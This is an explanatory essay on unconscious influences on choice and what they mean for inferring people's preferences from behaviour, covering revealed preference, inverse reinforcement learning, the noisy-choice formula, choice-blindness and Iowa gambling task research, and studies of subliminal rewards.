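# Unconscious motivation and the inference of what people want from their behaviour

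## What an unconscious preference is, and how choices are used to infer preferences

A preference is a person's ranking of options, such as tea above coffee. It is unconscious when it guides what the person does but the person does not know of it or cannot report it. Unconscious preferences are one kind of unconscious influence on choice, and some other kinds involve no ranking at all. Psychologists have argued about both unconscious preferences and the wider class of influences for more than a century. The subject also matters to economists, marketing researchers and the designers of recommender systems and AI assistants, who often infer what people want from what people do. That inference can go wrong if something other than a want led to the behaviour.

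A person spends ten evenings on the sofa with an open bag of crisps within reach, and eats from it on seven of them. An observer who has only this record can't be sure why. The person may well like crisps and want some on most evenings. But they might also eat because the bag is open and close, and never have noticed that they would eat far less often if it were in a cupboard. They might eat when they are lonely and mistake the feeling for hunger. Or they might have resolved to stop, and be annoyed to see themselves eating anyway.

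### Cue, effect and motive

To call the eating "unconscious" settles little until one adds what the person is unaware of.

A person may be unaware of the cue that prompts a behaviour. A faint smell of salt and oil, or a bag of food at the edge of vision, could start someone eating without the person noticing either. Experimenters create this condition deliberately by masking, which means showing a word or picture so that viewers cannot consciously see it.

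A person may also notice the cue but miss its effect. The person on the sofa knows that the bag is open but would deny that this makes any difference. The social psychologists Wegner and Bargh cite a well-known example in their 1998 handbook chapter on control and automaticity. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané found that the number of other people present affected how likely a participant was to help in an emergency. When asked afterwards, all the participants said that they had been aware of the others but did not feel that this had made any difference to what they did.

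The person may also be unaware of the motive, the state that moves them towards the crisps. They may know that an open bag tempts them, but think they are eating out of hunger when they are eating out of boredom. Someone can also know the motive but miss the cue, as when they feel a craving for salt without realising that a smell set it off.

Researchers draw these distinctions slightly differently. Chartrand (2005), in *The Role of Conscious Awareness in Consumer Behavior*, separates awareness of the features of the environment that trigger an automatic process, awareness of the process, and awareness of its outcome, and urges researchers to specify which the consumer lacks. Rothkirch and Hesselmann (2017), in *What We Talk about When We Talk about Unconscious Processing*, distinguish unawareness of the stimulus, of the relation between stimulus and behaviour, and of the response. Neither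 list has a separate entry for motives. A motive could count as an outcome in Chartrand's scheme, as when the sight of the bag sets off a wish for comfort that the person may or may not notice. But motives deserve their own entry when the aim is to infer preferences, because they are closest to what the observer is trying to find out.

It is hard to show that someone is unaware of an effect on their behaviour because, as Rothkirch and Hesselmann note, there is no clear standard for how little a person must know about the link between a stimulus and their behaviour before the link counts as unconscious. Researchers often avoid this problem by masking the stimulus, but they are then studying people who cannot see the bag, rather than people who don't suspect that it influences them. *The perspectival shift*, a critique of how Bargh defines the unconscious, finds a related ambiguity in any definition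 based on a failure to detect or report. Such a definition covers both processes that introspection can never reach and processes that a person fails to report on one occasion but might have noticed on another. Someone who has never thought about where the crisps stand may, if a friend raises it, say at once that of course it matters. When people say that the bag did not influence them, they are reporting a theory about themselves, and their answer doesn't show whether they saw the bag. People with such theories can deny a real influence or claim one that did not exist.

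### Automatic behaviour and weakness of will

Writers often run automatic behaviour together with unconscious behaviour. In 1994 Bargh broke automaticity down into four features, which Wegner and Bargh take as a working definition:

- **Awareness:** the person does not notice the process.
- **Intention:** the person did not mean to start it.
- **Efficiency:** it takes little attention, so it can run alongside other tasks.
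- **Control:** the person finds it hard to stop or hold back, even when they know about it.

Eating crisps on the sofa is automatic by the tests of efficiency and control, because it takes so little attention that the person can still follow the film, and stopping halfway down the bag is hard. The person does know that they are eating, though, and may have opened the bag on purpose, so the behaviour is not automatic by the tests of awareness and intention.

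Early theories did not allow a process to be partly automatic and partly controlled. *The Nature of Unconscious Attention to Subliminal Cues* traces this view to the psychologists Posner and Snyder, who held that an automatic process must begin without intention, resist interference and run without awareness. Later accounts dropped the requirement that these features occur together. According to Wegner and Bargh, conscious control requires an intention, a feeling of control, effort and some monitoring of the result, and a process that lacks any one of these counts as automatic. Driving and typing, for example, begin with a decision and then run with little guidance.

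Experiments by Shiffrin and Schneider in 1977 show how a deliberate task becomes efficient with practice. Participants searched a rapidly changing display for a target, and at first the search took longer when the display held more items. After many trials in which the same items always served as targets, they found a target among sixteen items as fast as among four. They still meant to search, so the search was both intended and efficient. The skill did not develop when an item was a target on some trials and a distractor on others. It seems to depend on consistent repetition, which sitting on the same sofa with the same bag every evening also provides.

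People can automatically do things they do not want to do. Wegner and Bargh retell William James's story about a husband whose wife sends him upstairs to dress because unexpected guests are coming to dinner. His mind is still on his day at work, and by the time the guests arrive he is in his nightclothes, asleep in bed. An observer who inferred his preferences from his actions would conclude that he preferred sleep to company. Most automatic acts, such as locking the front door, do serve people's purposes, so automaticity does not show that an act was unwanted either. Social psychologists have tended to treat automatic behaviour as more genuine than controlled behaviour, because people need control to edit what they show others. Wegner and Bargh think this assumption is not always safe, since people sometimes do a thing automatically precisely because they are trying not to. For example,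 someone who tries to suppress a thought while tired or distracted has it more often.

A weak-willed person need not be unaware of anything. They know that the bag is open, how open bags affect them, and that they are after the salt. They think it would be better to abstain, but they eat anyway. Someone who lies in a warm bed, repeatedly resolving to get up, is in the same condition. Information would not help such a person much, but it might help someone who had overlooked the effect of the bag. Darley and Latané similarly hoped that bystanders might resist the pull of the situation once they understood it. A record of eating on 7 evenings out of 10 would not distinguish between the two people, and there is a further dispute over whether the eating or the resolution shows what a weak-willed person wants.

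### Revealed preference and inverse reinforcement learning

Economists have a method for inferring preferences, called revealed preference, that sets this psychology aside. Paul Samuelson laid its foundations in 1938, when he proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on what people buy, with no claim about the satisfaction they feel. If a shopper takes apples when pears were also within the budget, the shopper has revealed a preference for apples over pears. The method requires only that choices be consistent, so the same shopper must not take the pears on another day when the apples are also affordable. Economists using it need no access to anyone's mind and do not have to trust what people say about themselves, which is an advantage if people often do not know why they choose as they do.

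A person who eats crisps on seven evenings and leaves the same bag alone on three breaks the rule if it is read strictly. We can keep the rule by assuming that the evenings differed, and that the person had eaten a late dinner on the three. We can also relax it by treating choice as partly random. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes rational choice with some randomness as a common assumption in econometrics and in the design of systems that interact with people.

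Inverse reinforcement learning extends the same idea from single purchases to sequences of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores how good each outcome is, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Given a month of the person's behaviour (the trip to the shop, the bag on the table, the fruit left to go soft), an algorithm would look for values of salt, effort, money and health that would explain it.

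Inferring a person's reward function has advantages over copying their behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out that a copy is of little use when the machine has to outperform the human, work in new surroundings, or be open to inspection. A reward function is also usually much shorter than a full description of the behaviour. The first algorithms for inferring reward functions, which Andrew Ng, Stuart Russell and Pieter Abbeel developed between 2000 and 2004, searched for the one under which the observed behaviour scores higher than other possible behaviour by the widest margin. A method that Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 has since largely replaced them. It treats people as noisily rational, meaning that they tend to take the better course of action but don't always do so.

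### The noisy-choice formula and a first reading of the crisps

The usual way to write this down makes the probability of an option rise with the exponential of its value. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, trace the idea of probabilistic choice to work by Luce in 1959, and the particular formula, known as the logit model, to McFadden in 1974. For two options, with v standing for value and T for the amount of noise, it runs:

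P(eat) = exp(v_eat / T) / [exp(v_eat / T) + exp(v_not / T)]

If the two values are equal, the person eats on half of the evenings. As the gap widens in favour of eating, the probability of eating approaches 1 but never reaches it. When T is large, the person chooses almost at random. When T is close to zero, the person almost always takes the better option, like the strict shopper.

Only the difference between the two values matters, so one can turn the formula round:

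v_eat − v_not = T × ln[P(eat) / P(not)]

With T set to 1 and a rate of 70%, the difference is ln(0.7 / 0.3) = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. On this first reading of the crisps, the person values eating 0.85 above not eating. The number has no natural unit, because it depends on the T the observer chooses. If the observer had set T to 2, the same ten evenings would have given 1.69, and with T at 0.5 they would have given 0.42. A single rate fixes only the ratio of value to noise, so people who use the formula commonly set the noise to 1 and measure value on the resulting scale.

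Ten evenings is also a small sample. Jern and colleagues handle this with Bayes's rule, which updates beliefs in the light of evidence. The observer starts with some view of which values are likely, asks how probable the observed choices would be under each, and shifts belief accordingly. Suppose the observer starts with equal belief in just three possibilities, that the person values eating crisps 0.85 more than not eating them, the same, or 0.85 less. If the person eats crisps on 7 evenings out of 10, the observer should then assign a probability of about 68% to the positive value, 30% to indifference, and 2% to the negative value. The evidence favours a liking for crisps, but a person with no preference would produce such a record quite often.

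How much a choice reveals depends on what else was on offer. In the main example that Jern and colleagues use, Alice orders the only lunch box with an aubergine sandwich, but it is also the only box with a cookie, so she may have chosen it for the cookie. Crisps also combine several attractions, such as salt, something to do with the hands, and no need to get up and cook. How much a choice reveals also depends on how likely people are to make it whatever their tastes. Somebody who takes one piece of a certain candy and gives up one piece each of four others must like it a good deal, whereas taking that candy along with three more, and giving up a single piece of another kind, shows very little because nearly anyone would do the same. Likewise, if nearly everybody eats from an open bag of crisps, doing so is weak evidence of a particular person's tastes.

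Ordinary people seem to reason much like this. Jern and colleagues showed participants 47 choices of this type and asked them to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested a preference for one item. The rankings agreed with the inverted formula's predictions, and in another experiment participants did not expect the people they were judging to choose the best option every time. These results are decent evidence about how people infer each other's preferences, but they cannot show that the inferences are correct, because the choosers were hypothetical and had no real preferences to check the answers against.

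Ho and Griffiths call a rule that predicts behaviour from wants a forward model, and one that infers wants from behaviour an inverse model. Any error in a forward model carries over when an observer inverts it. Ho and Griffiths say plainly that people do not always choose rationally, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began to document in the 1970s. There are better forward models than those that assume rational choice. In one study of more than 10,000 pairs of gambles, a neural network with no psychological theory built in predicted people's choices better than every existing theory, once it had all the data. But a model can predict well without a correct account of wants. The forecast "The person will eat on about 70% of evenings" could be accurate for the lonely eater, the annoyed eater and the one who has never thought about where the bag stands.

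To get from the forecast to a statement about value, the observer has to assume that nothing but value and random noise moves the choice. Jern and colleagues say why they include randomness at all: it accounts for hidden factors that might contribute to a decision. Any unnoticed influence therefore goes into the noise. There it does no lasting harm as long as it favours eating on some evenings and abstaining on others. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that human departures from rationality are often systematic. They mention inconsistency over time, loss aversion, forgetfulness and false beliefs, and warn that if a learner assumes mere noise, repeated mistakes of the same kind throw the inference off. (They also prove a stronger result, that even a complete record of behaviour fits many different combinations of wants and errors.)

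The difference shows up over many evenings. Suppose the person eats on 70 evenings out of 100. Among the three candidate values, the evidence now favours 0.85 over indifference by about 3,700 to 1, up from a little over 2 to 1 after ten evenings. If only value and random noise affect the choice, the observer is right to be so confident, because the accidents of single evenings have averaged out. But suppose the person is in fact indifferent, and the sight of the open bag raises the rate from 50% to 70%. The record and the odds are the same, but the odds now favour a false answer, and more evenings at this rate would make the observer more confident in it.

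Whether 0.85 measures a want therefore depends on two facts about people that we can't derive from a formula: whether cues, effects and motives they fail to notice change what they choose, and whether any such changes go in the same direction evening after evening.

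## Whether people know why they choose

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. They argued that people instead explain their choices using common theories about why anyone would act that way. On this view, if an observer cannot tell from ten evenings why someone eats crisps, asking that person will often reveal little.

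### Four identical pairs of stockings

In their best-known example, researchers posing as consumer surveyors in a shop laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked passers-by to evaluate them. The pairs were identical, but people tended to prefer the one on the far right. PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* reports that they preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by four to one. When the researchers asked for reasons, people cited things like quality, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked directly about position, virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare.

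The noisy-choice formula has no term for position, so an observer using it would infer that shoppers value the right-hand pair of stockings well above an identical pair. With T at 1, odds of four to one correspond to a difference in value of ln 4, or about 1.39, compared with 0.85 for the crisps on the same scale.

Position can influence a choice without being noticed, but this is a poor example of an unconscious preference. The four pairs were identical, so shoppers had nothing to rank, and the result gives no reason to think that they secretly like things on the right. If the pairs had differed, say in colour, a shopper who cared about the difference might have found the better pair wherever it lay. The experiment measured the effect of position when nothing else separates the options, which is rarely the case in a shop.

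Nisbett and Wilson also argued that people explain their own judgements using the same common theories as onlookers, which may happen to be right. In an experiment that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows, participants read a file on a woman applying for a job and judged her on several traits. The experimenters varied details in the file, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during an interview, to measure how each detail affected the judgements. Participants said how much each detail had affected them, and other people, who had not read the file, guessed how much such details would matter. The participants' answers closely resembled the outsiders' guesses, and neither matched the real effects well, except for judgements of her intelligence. If the participants had been looking inward, they should have been more accurate than the outsiders.

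### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stocking study showed that people left out something that affected them, but it could not show that the reasons they gave were false. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues collected explanations that could not be true accounts of the choice. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed the participant a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

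Participants caught at most about a quarter of the swaps, counting people who claimed afterwards to have suspected something. When they missed a swap, they usually explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Raters found these explanations about as emotional, specific and certain as the ones people gave for their real choices. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

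Hall, Johansson and colleagues used the method in a supermarket in *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010). They invited 180 shoppers to taste two jams, or smell two teas, and say which they preferred. The researchers then secretly switched the contents of the containers, and the shoppers sampled what they thought was their favourite again and explained what they liked about it. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches. Even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they detected no more than half.

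A person who misses the swap cannot be accurately recalling why they chose the face in their hand, because they never chose it. So people can explain a choice fluently and in detail without knowing what moved them, and neither they nor a listener can tell this from the explanation's tone. This does not show that they were wrong about the choices that nobody tampered with. A missed swap also does not reveal a hidden preference for the other face, because someone who finds two strangers about equally attractive may have only a weak preference and little reason to notice the swap. The jam results partly fit this explanation, since shoppers caught more switches when the flavours differed more. But shoppers missed at least half of the switches between cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, even though they had tasted both a moment earlier, and it is hard to believe that all those who missed the switch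 had been close to indifferent.

The original choice in these experiments is still usable evidence of what the person preferred, but the person's explanation would mislead someone trying to infer that preference, even though it was sincere.

### What a fair test of awareness requires

The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks think that their colleagues have concluded far too much from results like these. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, describe how such studies usually work. An experimenter shows that some cue affects what people do, finds no sign of the cue in what people say, and infers that it worked unconsciously. The inference is only as good as the questions. They set four requirements for these, which are easy to illustrate with the person on the sofa:

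- **Reliability:** things that do not affect the eating should not affect the answer. A person who is ashamed of eating so many crisps may give a more flattering reason than the one they know to be true.
- **Relevance:** the questions should target only information that bears on the behaviour. If the person eats because the crisps are salty, asking about the brand will make them look ignorant of their own reasons.
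- **Immediacy:** the experimenter should ask during the behaviour or as soon as possible afterwards, provided that asking does not change it. By next week the person may have forgotten.
- **Sensitivity:** the experimenter should make remembering as easy as possible, for example by asking on the sofa with the bag in view.

The stocking study did well on immediacy, because the researchers asked on the spot. Its reliability is open to doubt, since a shopper who has just praised a pair's quality may not want to tell a stranger that she chose it because it was on the end. But Newell and Shanks mainly question its relevance, drawing on an objection that Smith and Miller raised in 1978. Shoppers mostly looked at the pairs one at a time from left to right. Suppose that each shopper preferred the current pair if it was no worse than the last one. With four identical pairs, this rule always leads to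 the rightmost pair. The shopper who says "quality" is then describing the rule correctly, and is also right to deny that position was the reason, because position affected only the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who sees flats from Monday to Thursday and takes Thursday's, where we would not say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice.

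Nobody has shown that the shoppers used this rule. Newell and Shanks say that to make the case for an unconscious influence, Nisbett and Wilson would have had to ask shoppers whether they compared each pair with the one before, and the shoppers would have had to deny it. Nisbett and Wilson did not ask, so their study does not establish whether the shoppers lacked insight. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the same study, likewise argues that sceptical readings have mistaken what introspection is supposed to reveal.

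This defence of the shoppers does not help an observer who wants to know their preferences. If Smith and Miller are right, the shoppers knew how they chose, but the figure of 1.39 is still false, because a conscious rule can make the order in which people look at things appear to be a ranking.

Experimenters can also detect influences that participants cannot, because they compare group averages. *The perspectival shift* objects to attributing these influences to the reasoning of individuals. Robin Hogarth, in a comment on Newell and Shanks, gives the example of a couple at a romantic dinner who deny that the lighting affected them. A researcher who compared many couples in bright and dim rooms might find an effect, but this couple have seen only one level of lighting, so they have no evidence either way. Likewise, some shoppers who took the right-hand stockings would have taken that pair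 wherever it lay, and neither the shoppers nor the researchers could tell which ones.

### The Iowa gambling task

People who could learn which of several options was better, and act on it, before they could say so would have something much closer to an unconscious preference than the stocking shoppers had. Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported what they believed was such a case in *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997). Their participants drew cards from four decks. Every card in two of the decks paid $100, but occasional large losses left a player $250 behind over ten cards. Cards in the other two decks paid only $50, but the losses were smaller, and a player came out $250 ahead over ten cards.

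The experimenters measured how much participants sweated before each draw. They also paused the game after 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, to ask participants what they knew and felt about it. Healthy participants began to sweat more before drawing from the bad decks, and to avoid those decks, before they could say what was wrong with them. Most voiced a hunch around the 50th card and could explain the game around the 80th. Bechara and colleagues concluded that bodily signals, which they called somatic markers, had guided the choices before conscious knowledge did.

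The questions came promptly, so the study satisfies immediacy fairly well. Sensitivity is a greater problem, because someone who half suspects that a deck is bad might well not mention it when asked a general question about what is going on. Tiago Maia and James McClelland tested this in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis* (2004). They had participants play the same game but asked them to rate each deck and estimate what they would win or lose from it. Participants reported knowledge of the better strategy more reliably than they acted on it. This suggests that participants in the earlier study seemed to choose well before they knew which decks were better because the questions they were asked were vague.

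Later experiments have not produced a clear case either. In *Why decision making may not require awareness*, McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) describe a modified version of the game in which participants learned to make good choices before they could say why, even by Maia and McClelland's criteria for awareness. They concede that the experiment had few participants for this purpose. In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, their reply to critics, Shanks and Newell draw the opposite conclusion from the same experiment, because the participants who answered the awareness questions showed above-chance knowledge, consistent with Maia and McClelland's findings. Among participants who did not answer the questions, choices followed bodily reactions only in those who were good at sensing their own heartbeat. Shanks and Newell take this as a sign that a bodily signal helps when a person can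 perceive it.

Researchers disagree about how much people learn in the game. Two other commentators, Steingroever and Wagenmakers, argue that players learn how often each deck produces a loss, but not which decks are good and which are bad. Shanks and Newell say that players in their own experiments did tell them apart. They add that if Steingroever and Wagenmakers are right, the game offers no evidence for unconscious influence.

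### The replies to Newell and Shanks

In the studies they reviewed, Newell and Shanks found little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions, and they concluded that theories of decision making should not give such influences a prominent role. Several commentators accepted their criticism of past methods but thought this conclusion was too strong.

Shlomi Sher and Piotr Winkielman reframed unconscious influence as a separation between cognition, which produces a choice, and metacognition, which lets a person report what produced it. They challenged Newell and Shanks to describe a mind in which the two could never separate. Shanks and Newell declined, because they do not deny that separation is possible. They claim that reportability is built into many mental states, so cognition and metacognition are far more tightly linked than most psychologists assume. They fully agreed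 with Sher and Winkielman about incentives. A researcher who hopes to demonstrate an unconscious influence wants to find an effect on behaviour without awareness of it, and a careless test of awareness makes it easy to find no awareness.

Ogilvie and Carruthers raised a different objection in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*. They argued that people may be able to state the factors behind a decision even if that knowledge wasn't conscious, or didn't affect the decision, when they made it. Someone playing the Iowa game could feel uneasy about a deck, avoid it, and only work out a low rating for it when the experimenter asks. Likewise, the person on the sofa could correctly name the open bag without having thought about it until asked. Shanks and Newell granted that many tests pick up knowledge that people construct afterwards, and that even a report given promptly may not reveal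 what caused the choice. They suggested checking whether choices follow verbal reports more closely than bodily reactions. They thought one study made it highly likely that choices in the Iowa game do, but wanted more research.

Uhlmann argues in *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition* that it is a problem to treat unawareness as a failure to find awareness, because no test can prove an absence and a sceptic can always say that a better question would have found something. Uhlmann therefore wants an equal burden of proof. Researchers who lack good evidence that an influence was unconscious should not assume that it was conscious, but should have to demonstrate that too. Shanks and Newell think that some research already demonstrates conscious influence. In conditioning experiments, where people learn that one event signals another, those who cannot report the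 link do not show the learned response. This is good evidence that awareness matters in conditioning, but it does not settle the burden of proof for the many choices that nobody has tested this way.

McLaren and colleagues raised a difficulty with immediacy. If an experimenter keeps asking people what they are relying on, they may start to rely on things they can state. Newell and Shanks had pointed to an experiment in which such questions did not change accuracy, but people can reach the same accuracy in different ways. McLaren and colleagues also offered evidence that does not depend on a failure to detect awareness. In their experiments, participants learned by trial and error to sort green squares by pressing one of two keys, without being told that the squares differed slightly in brightness or hue. They then sorted a much wider range of squares without feedback. Participants who could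 name the relevant attribute became more accurate as the squares became more extreme. The others showed peak shift, a pattern also seen in pigeons, in which performance is best a little beyond the training examples and then declines.

If people who cannot state a rule behave in a distinctive way, it is hard to argue that they used the rule consciously and forgot to mention it. Shanks and Newell acknowledged that these results were impressive evidence for unconscious influences, though they wanted to see them repeated with questions during the task. Their acknowledgement is significant because they are critics of the field, but the task was sorting squares by shade, which is very different from wanting something.

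Researchers also disagreed about whether unconscious thought can improve a choice. In 2006 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported that 60% of participants picked the best of several cars after a few minutes of distraction, compared with 25% of those who had spent the time thinking. If this were generally true, an observer might have reason to trust a person's unreflective choices over their considered ones. Newell and Shanks object that the result could equally mean that thinking made the choices worse. To show that unconscious thought helps, experiments would also have to find that people choose better after distraction than when they decide immediately, and few had found both. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn did not find the effect under the conditions that a favourable review had identified as best for it.

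Shanks and Newell's thesis is also narrower than it may seem, because they doubt that habits involve decisions at all. In their view, a decision requires weighing outcomes, whereas a cue triggers a habit without that weighing. Their thesis therefore doesn't cover someone who reaches into the bag from habit, and such a case is not evidence against it.

Later, 32 researchers with differing views, including Shanks, tried to reach agreement. Their paper, *Studying unconscious processing* (Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025), makes ten recommendations for designing, analysing and reporting experiments, and lists nine issues they could not settle. They expect some of the recommendations to change. In *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, Phillips welcomes most of the advice but predicts that researchers would still disagree if everyone followed it, because they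 differ over the theory of consciousness itself. Research on the Iowa game partly supports both views. Asking players better questions changed what psychologists believed about the game, but someone who doubts that people's reports reveal the causes of their choices can still doubt the players' answers.

### Stated weights and weights estimated from choices

Most of these experiments test whether people notice one particular influence. Other studies test how well people know the overall balance of their reasons. In these studies, a person judges many cases that vary in several respects, and a researcher uses statistics to estimate how much weight the person gave each respect. The person then says how much weight they gave each one, and the researcher correlates the two sets of weights. A correlation of 1 means the stated weights rise and fall exactly in step with the estimated ones, and 0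 means they are unrelated.

Early results were discouraging. Newell and Shanks cite a 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers in which the correlation was only 0.34. But they describe several ways such studies can understate what people know. The estimated weights are based on every judgement, while people typically state their own weights once, at the end. People may also answer a different question from the one the researcher has in mind, such as how important something is in general. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study of how people would allocate donor kidneys, many participants confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy. Most liked the idea that they had weighed up features of the patients, but they could give only relative weights.

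The design of the cases can also make people seem to have less insight than they do. Newell and Shanks give the example of a doctor who treats being overweight and having high blood pressure as interchangeable signs, since real patients often have both. If the researcher invents patients in whom the two are unrelated, the doctor may rely on one for some patients and on the other for the rest. A statistical analysis will then give each sign a moderate weight, and the doctor, who calls both very important, will seem to lack insight.

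People do better when they only have to recognise their own weights. In a study from 2000, doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, the researchers showed each doctor 12 bar charts of estimated weights, including the doctor's own, and asked the doctor to pick the three that looked closest to their own approach. Doctors included their own chart 48% of the time, against the 25% expected from guessing. They must have recognised something of their own approach, though this is well short of full self-knowledge.

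The most careful recent evidence on preferences, as opposed to professional judgements, comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Earlier studies had assumed that everyone weighs up all of an option's attributes and adds them together. Morris and colleagues allowed for short cuts, such as choosing by a single attribute, and found that only 40% of participants fitted the earlier assumption. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of options with nine attributes each. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size and nearby traffic. In another they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. After choosing, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute and whether they had used each short cut.

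The correlation between a person's stated and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Around half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which made accurate reporting easier because they only had to name it. When people who used only one attribute were excluded, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and 0.52 for films. People were less good at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified the right combination of shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

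Morris and colleagues also compared participants with outsiders, as Nisbett and Wilson had, but got a different result. They showed new participants all the choices that one original participant had made, and paid them according to how accurately they described that person's weights. The outsiders' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which was 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the original participants' own. An attentive outsider can therefore learn a good deal from someone's choices, but the person who made them usually knows more. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the likely explanation, although they can't rule out that people were using private memories or theories about themselves.

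Individual accuracy varied widely around the averages, from near perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation is noise, because each person's correlation is based on only nine attributes. None of the traits that the researchers measured reliably predicted who would do well, and neither did people's ratings of their own self-insight. An observer therefore has no simple way to tell whose stated reasons to believe.

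The result surprised specialists. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for the homes, the mean guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80. If the field so badly underestimated how well people know why they choose, it may have given too much weight to examples like the stockings.

Still, the conditions of the experiment favoured self-knowledge. The researchers told participants in advance to pay attention to how they were choosing, made them wait seven seconds before each choice, and set out the attributes in a table. They acknowledge that an attribute may be harder to notice when nobody has labelled it. They also asked only about the nine attributes in the table. Because they shuffled the order of the options, any general tendency to pick the one on a particular side would have added noise to their estimates. A participant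 could therefore have reported all nine weights perfectly and still been as unaware of the influence of position as the shoppers with the stockings. Morris and colleagues suggest an experiment closer to the example of the open bag of crisps, which would use subtle visual cues to change how people choose and test whether they can report the change.

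## Rewards and goals presented below awareness

The shoppers who judged the stockings could see where each pair lay, so psychologists can still argue over what the shoppers noticed. Experimenters can avoid that argument by masking the cue and testing whether it changes what people do. If a masked reward makes people work harder, or a masked face makes them drink more, some behaviour has causes that people could not report even under careful questioning.

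### How to hide a picture and check that it worked

An ordinary computer screen redraws its image 60 times a second, so it can't show a picture for less than about 17 milliseconds. People can often make out a picture shown alone for that long, but they usually can't if a mask, such as a jumble of shapes or a different face, immediately replaces it. Psychologists call a picture subliminal when it stays below the threshold of awareness.

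Experimenters commonly check that the mask worked in two ways. They ask people whether they saw anything, or they make people guess between two answers and count how often they are right. Someone who sees nothing should be right about half the time. Forced guessing is the stricter check, because people who say they saw nothing may still guess better than chance, perhaps from a glimpse they didn't trust.

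### Squeezing harder for an unseen coin

Pessiglione and colleagues (2007), in *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, asked whether people would work harder for a reward they could not see. Eighteen people lay in a brain scanner holding a grip. On each trial, a pound or a penny appeared between two masks for 17, 50 or 100 milliseconds. The person then squeezed the grip, having been told that a harder squeeze would earn them a larger share of the coin. Each coin appeared 45 times at each duration. In a practice task beforehand, everyone reported seeing only the mask at 50 milliseconds.

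People squeezed harder for pounds than for pennies at all three durations. At 50 and 100 milliseconds, but not at 17, they also sweated more for pounds, and the ventral pallidum, a region deep in the brain that animal studies link to reward, responded more strongly.

The text gives a significance level for the difference in force (P below 0.01) but not its size. With 18 people and a one-sided test for greater force with pounds, reaching that level requires an average difference at least 0.6 times its standard deviation across people. The effect was therefore fairly consistent from person to person, but we can't tell from this how much harder they squeezed. Scitizen's *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, a popular account of the experiment, describes subliminal motivation as similar in kind to conscious motivation but much less efficient.

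Several studies have found that unseen rewards affect both physical and mental tasks, according to Hinze, Uslu and colleagues (2021) in *The effect of subliminal incentives on goal-directed eye movements*. Takarada and Nozaki (2014), in *Maximal Voluntary Force Strengthened by the Enhancement of Motor System State*, found that words about effort raised people's maximum grip force when plainly visible positive words followed them. However, they describe the effort words as "barely visible", which is a weaker claim than saying nobody saw them. Their later paper, *Motivational goal-priming with or without awareness produces faster and stronger force exertion* (2018), reports that fully visible words work too.

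Unseen rewards may motivate people only if they already know what the rewards are worth. In *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans* (2021), Skora and colleagues tested whether people could use wins and losses to learn which masked symbols to act on. People learned this only when they were aware of the symbols. By contrast, the people in the scanner had learned what a pound was worth long before the experiment.

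The participants did prefer pounds to pennies, and would have said so. An observer who inferred this preference from their grip would have been right, even though the participants had not consciously seen the coins. An unnoticed cue therefore need not mislead an observer about what someone wants, because it may activate a preference the person already has and endorses.

### Choosing the unaware participants afterwards

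After the squeezing task, participants saw more masked coins and guessed which was which. At 17 milliseconds, none of the 18 did significantly better than chance. At 50 milliseconds, only six guessed at chance, although all 18 had earlier said that they saw nothing at that duration. To isolate unconscious motivation, Pessiglione and colleagues analysed only these 24 cases of guessing at chance. Grip force and the response of the ventral pallidum were still higher for pounds.

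Selecting people by their test scores is risky because luck affects those scores. Suppose 100 people all glimpse the coins well enough to guess right 60% of the time, and each makes 20 guesses. About 24 will be unlucky and get 10 or fewer right. Their average score will be about 46%, and an experimenter who keeps only these people will conclude that they saw nothing. If they took the test again, they would average 60%, like everyone else. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People chosen for an extreme score tend to score closer to the average next time because their luck does not repeat.

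If glimpsing a pound makes people squeeze harder, those 24 people will squeeze harder for pounds too. This will look like proof of unconscious motivation, even though they saw as much as anyone else. Testing them again would reveal the mistake, as long as the experimenter judged their awareness only by the new scores.

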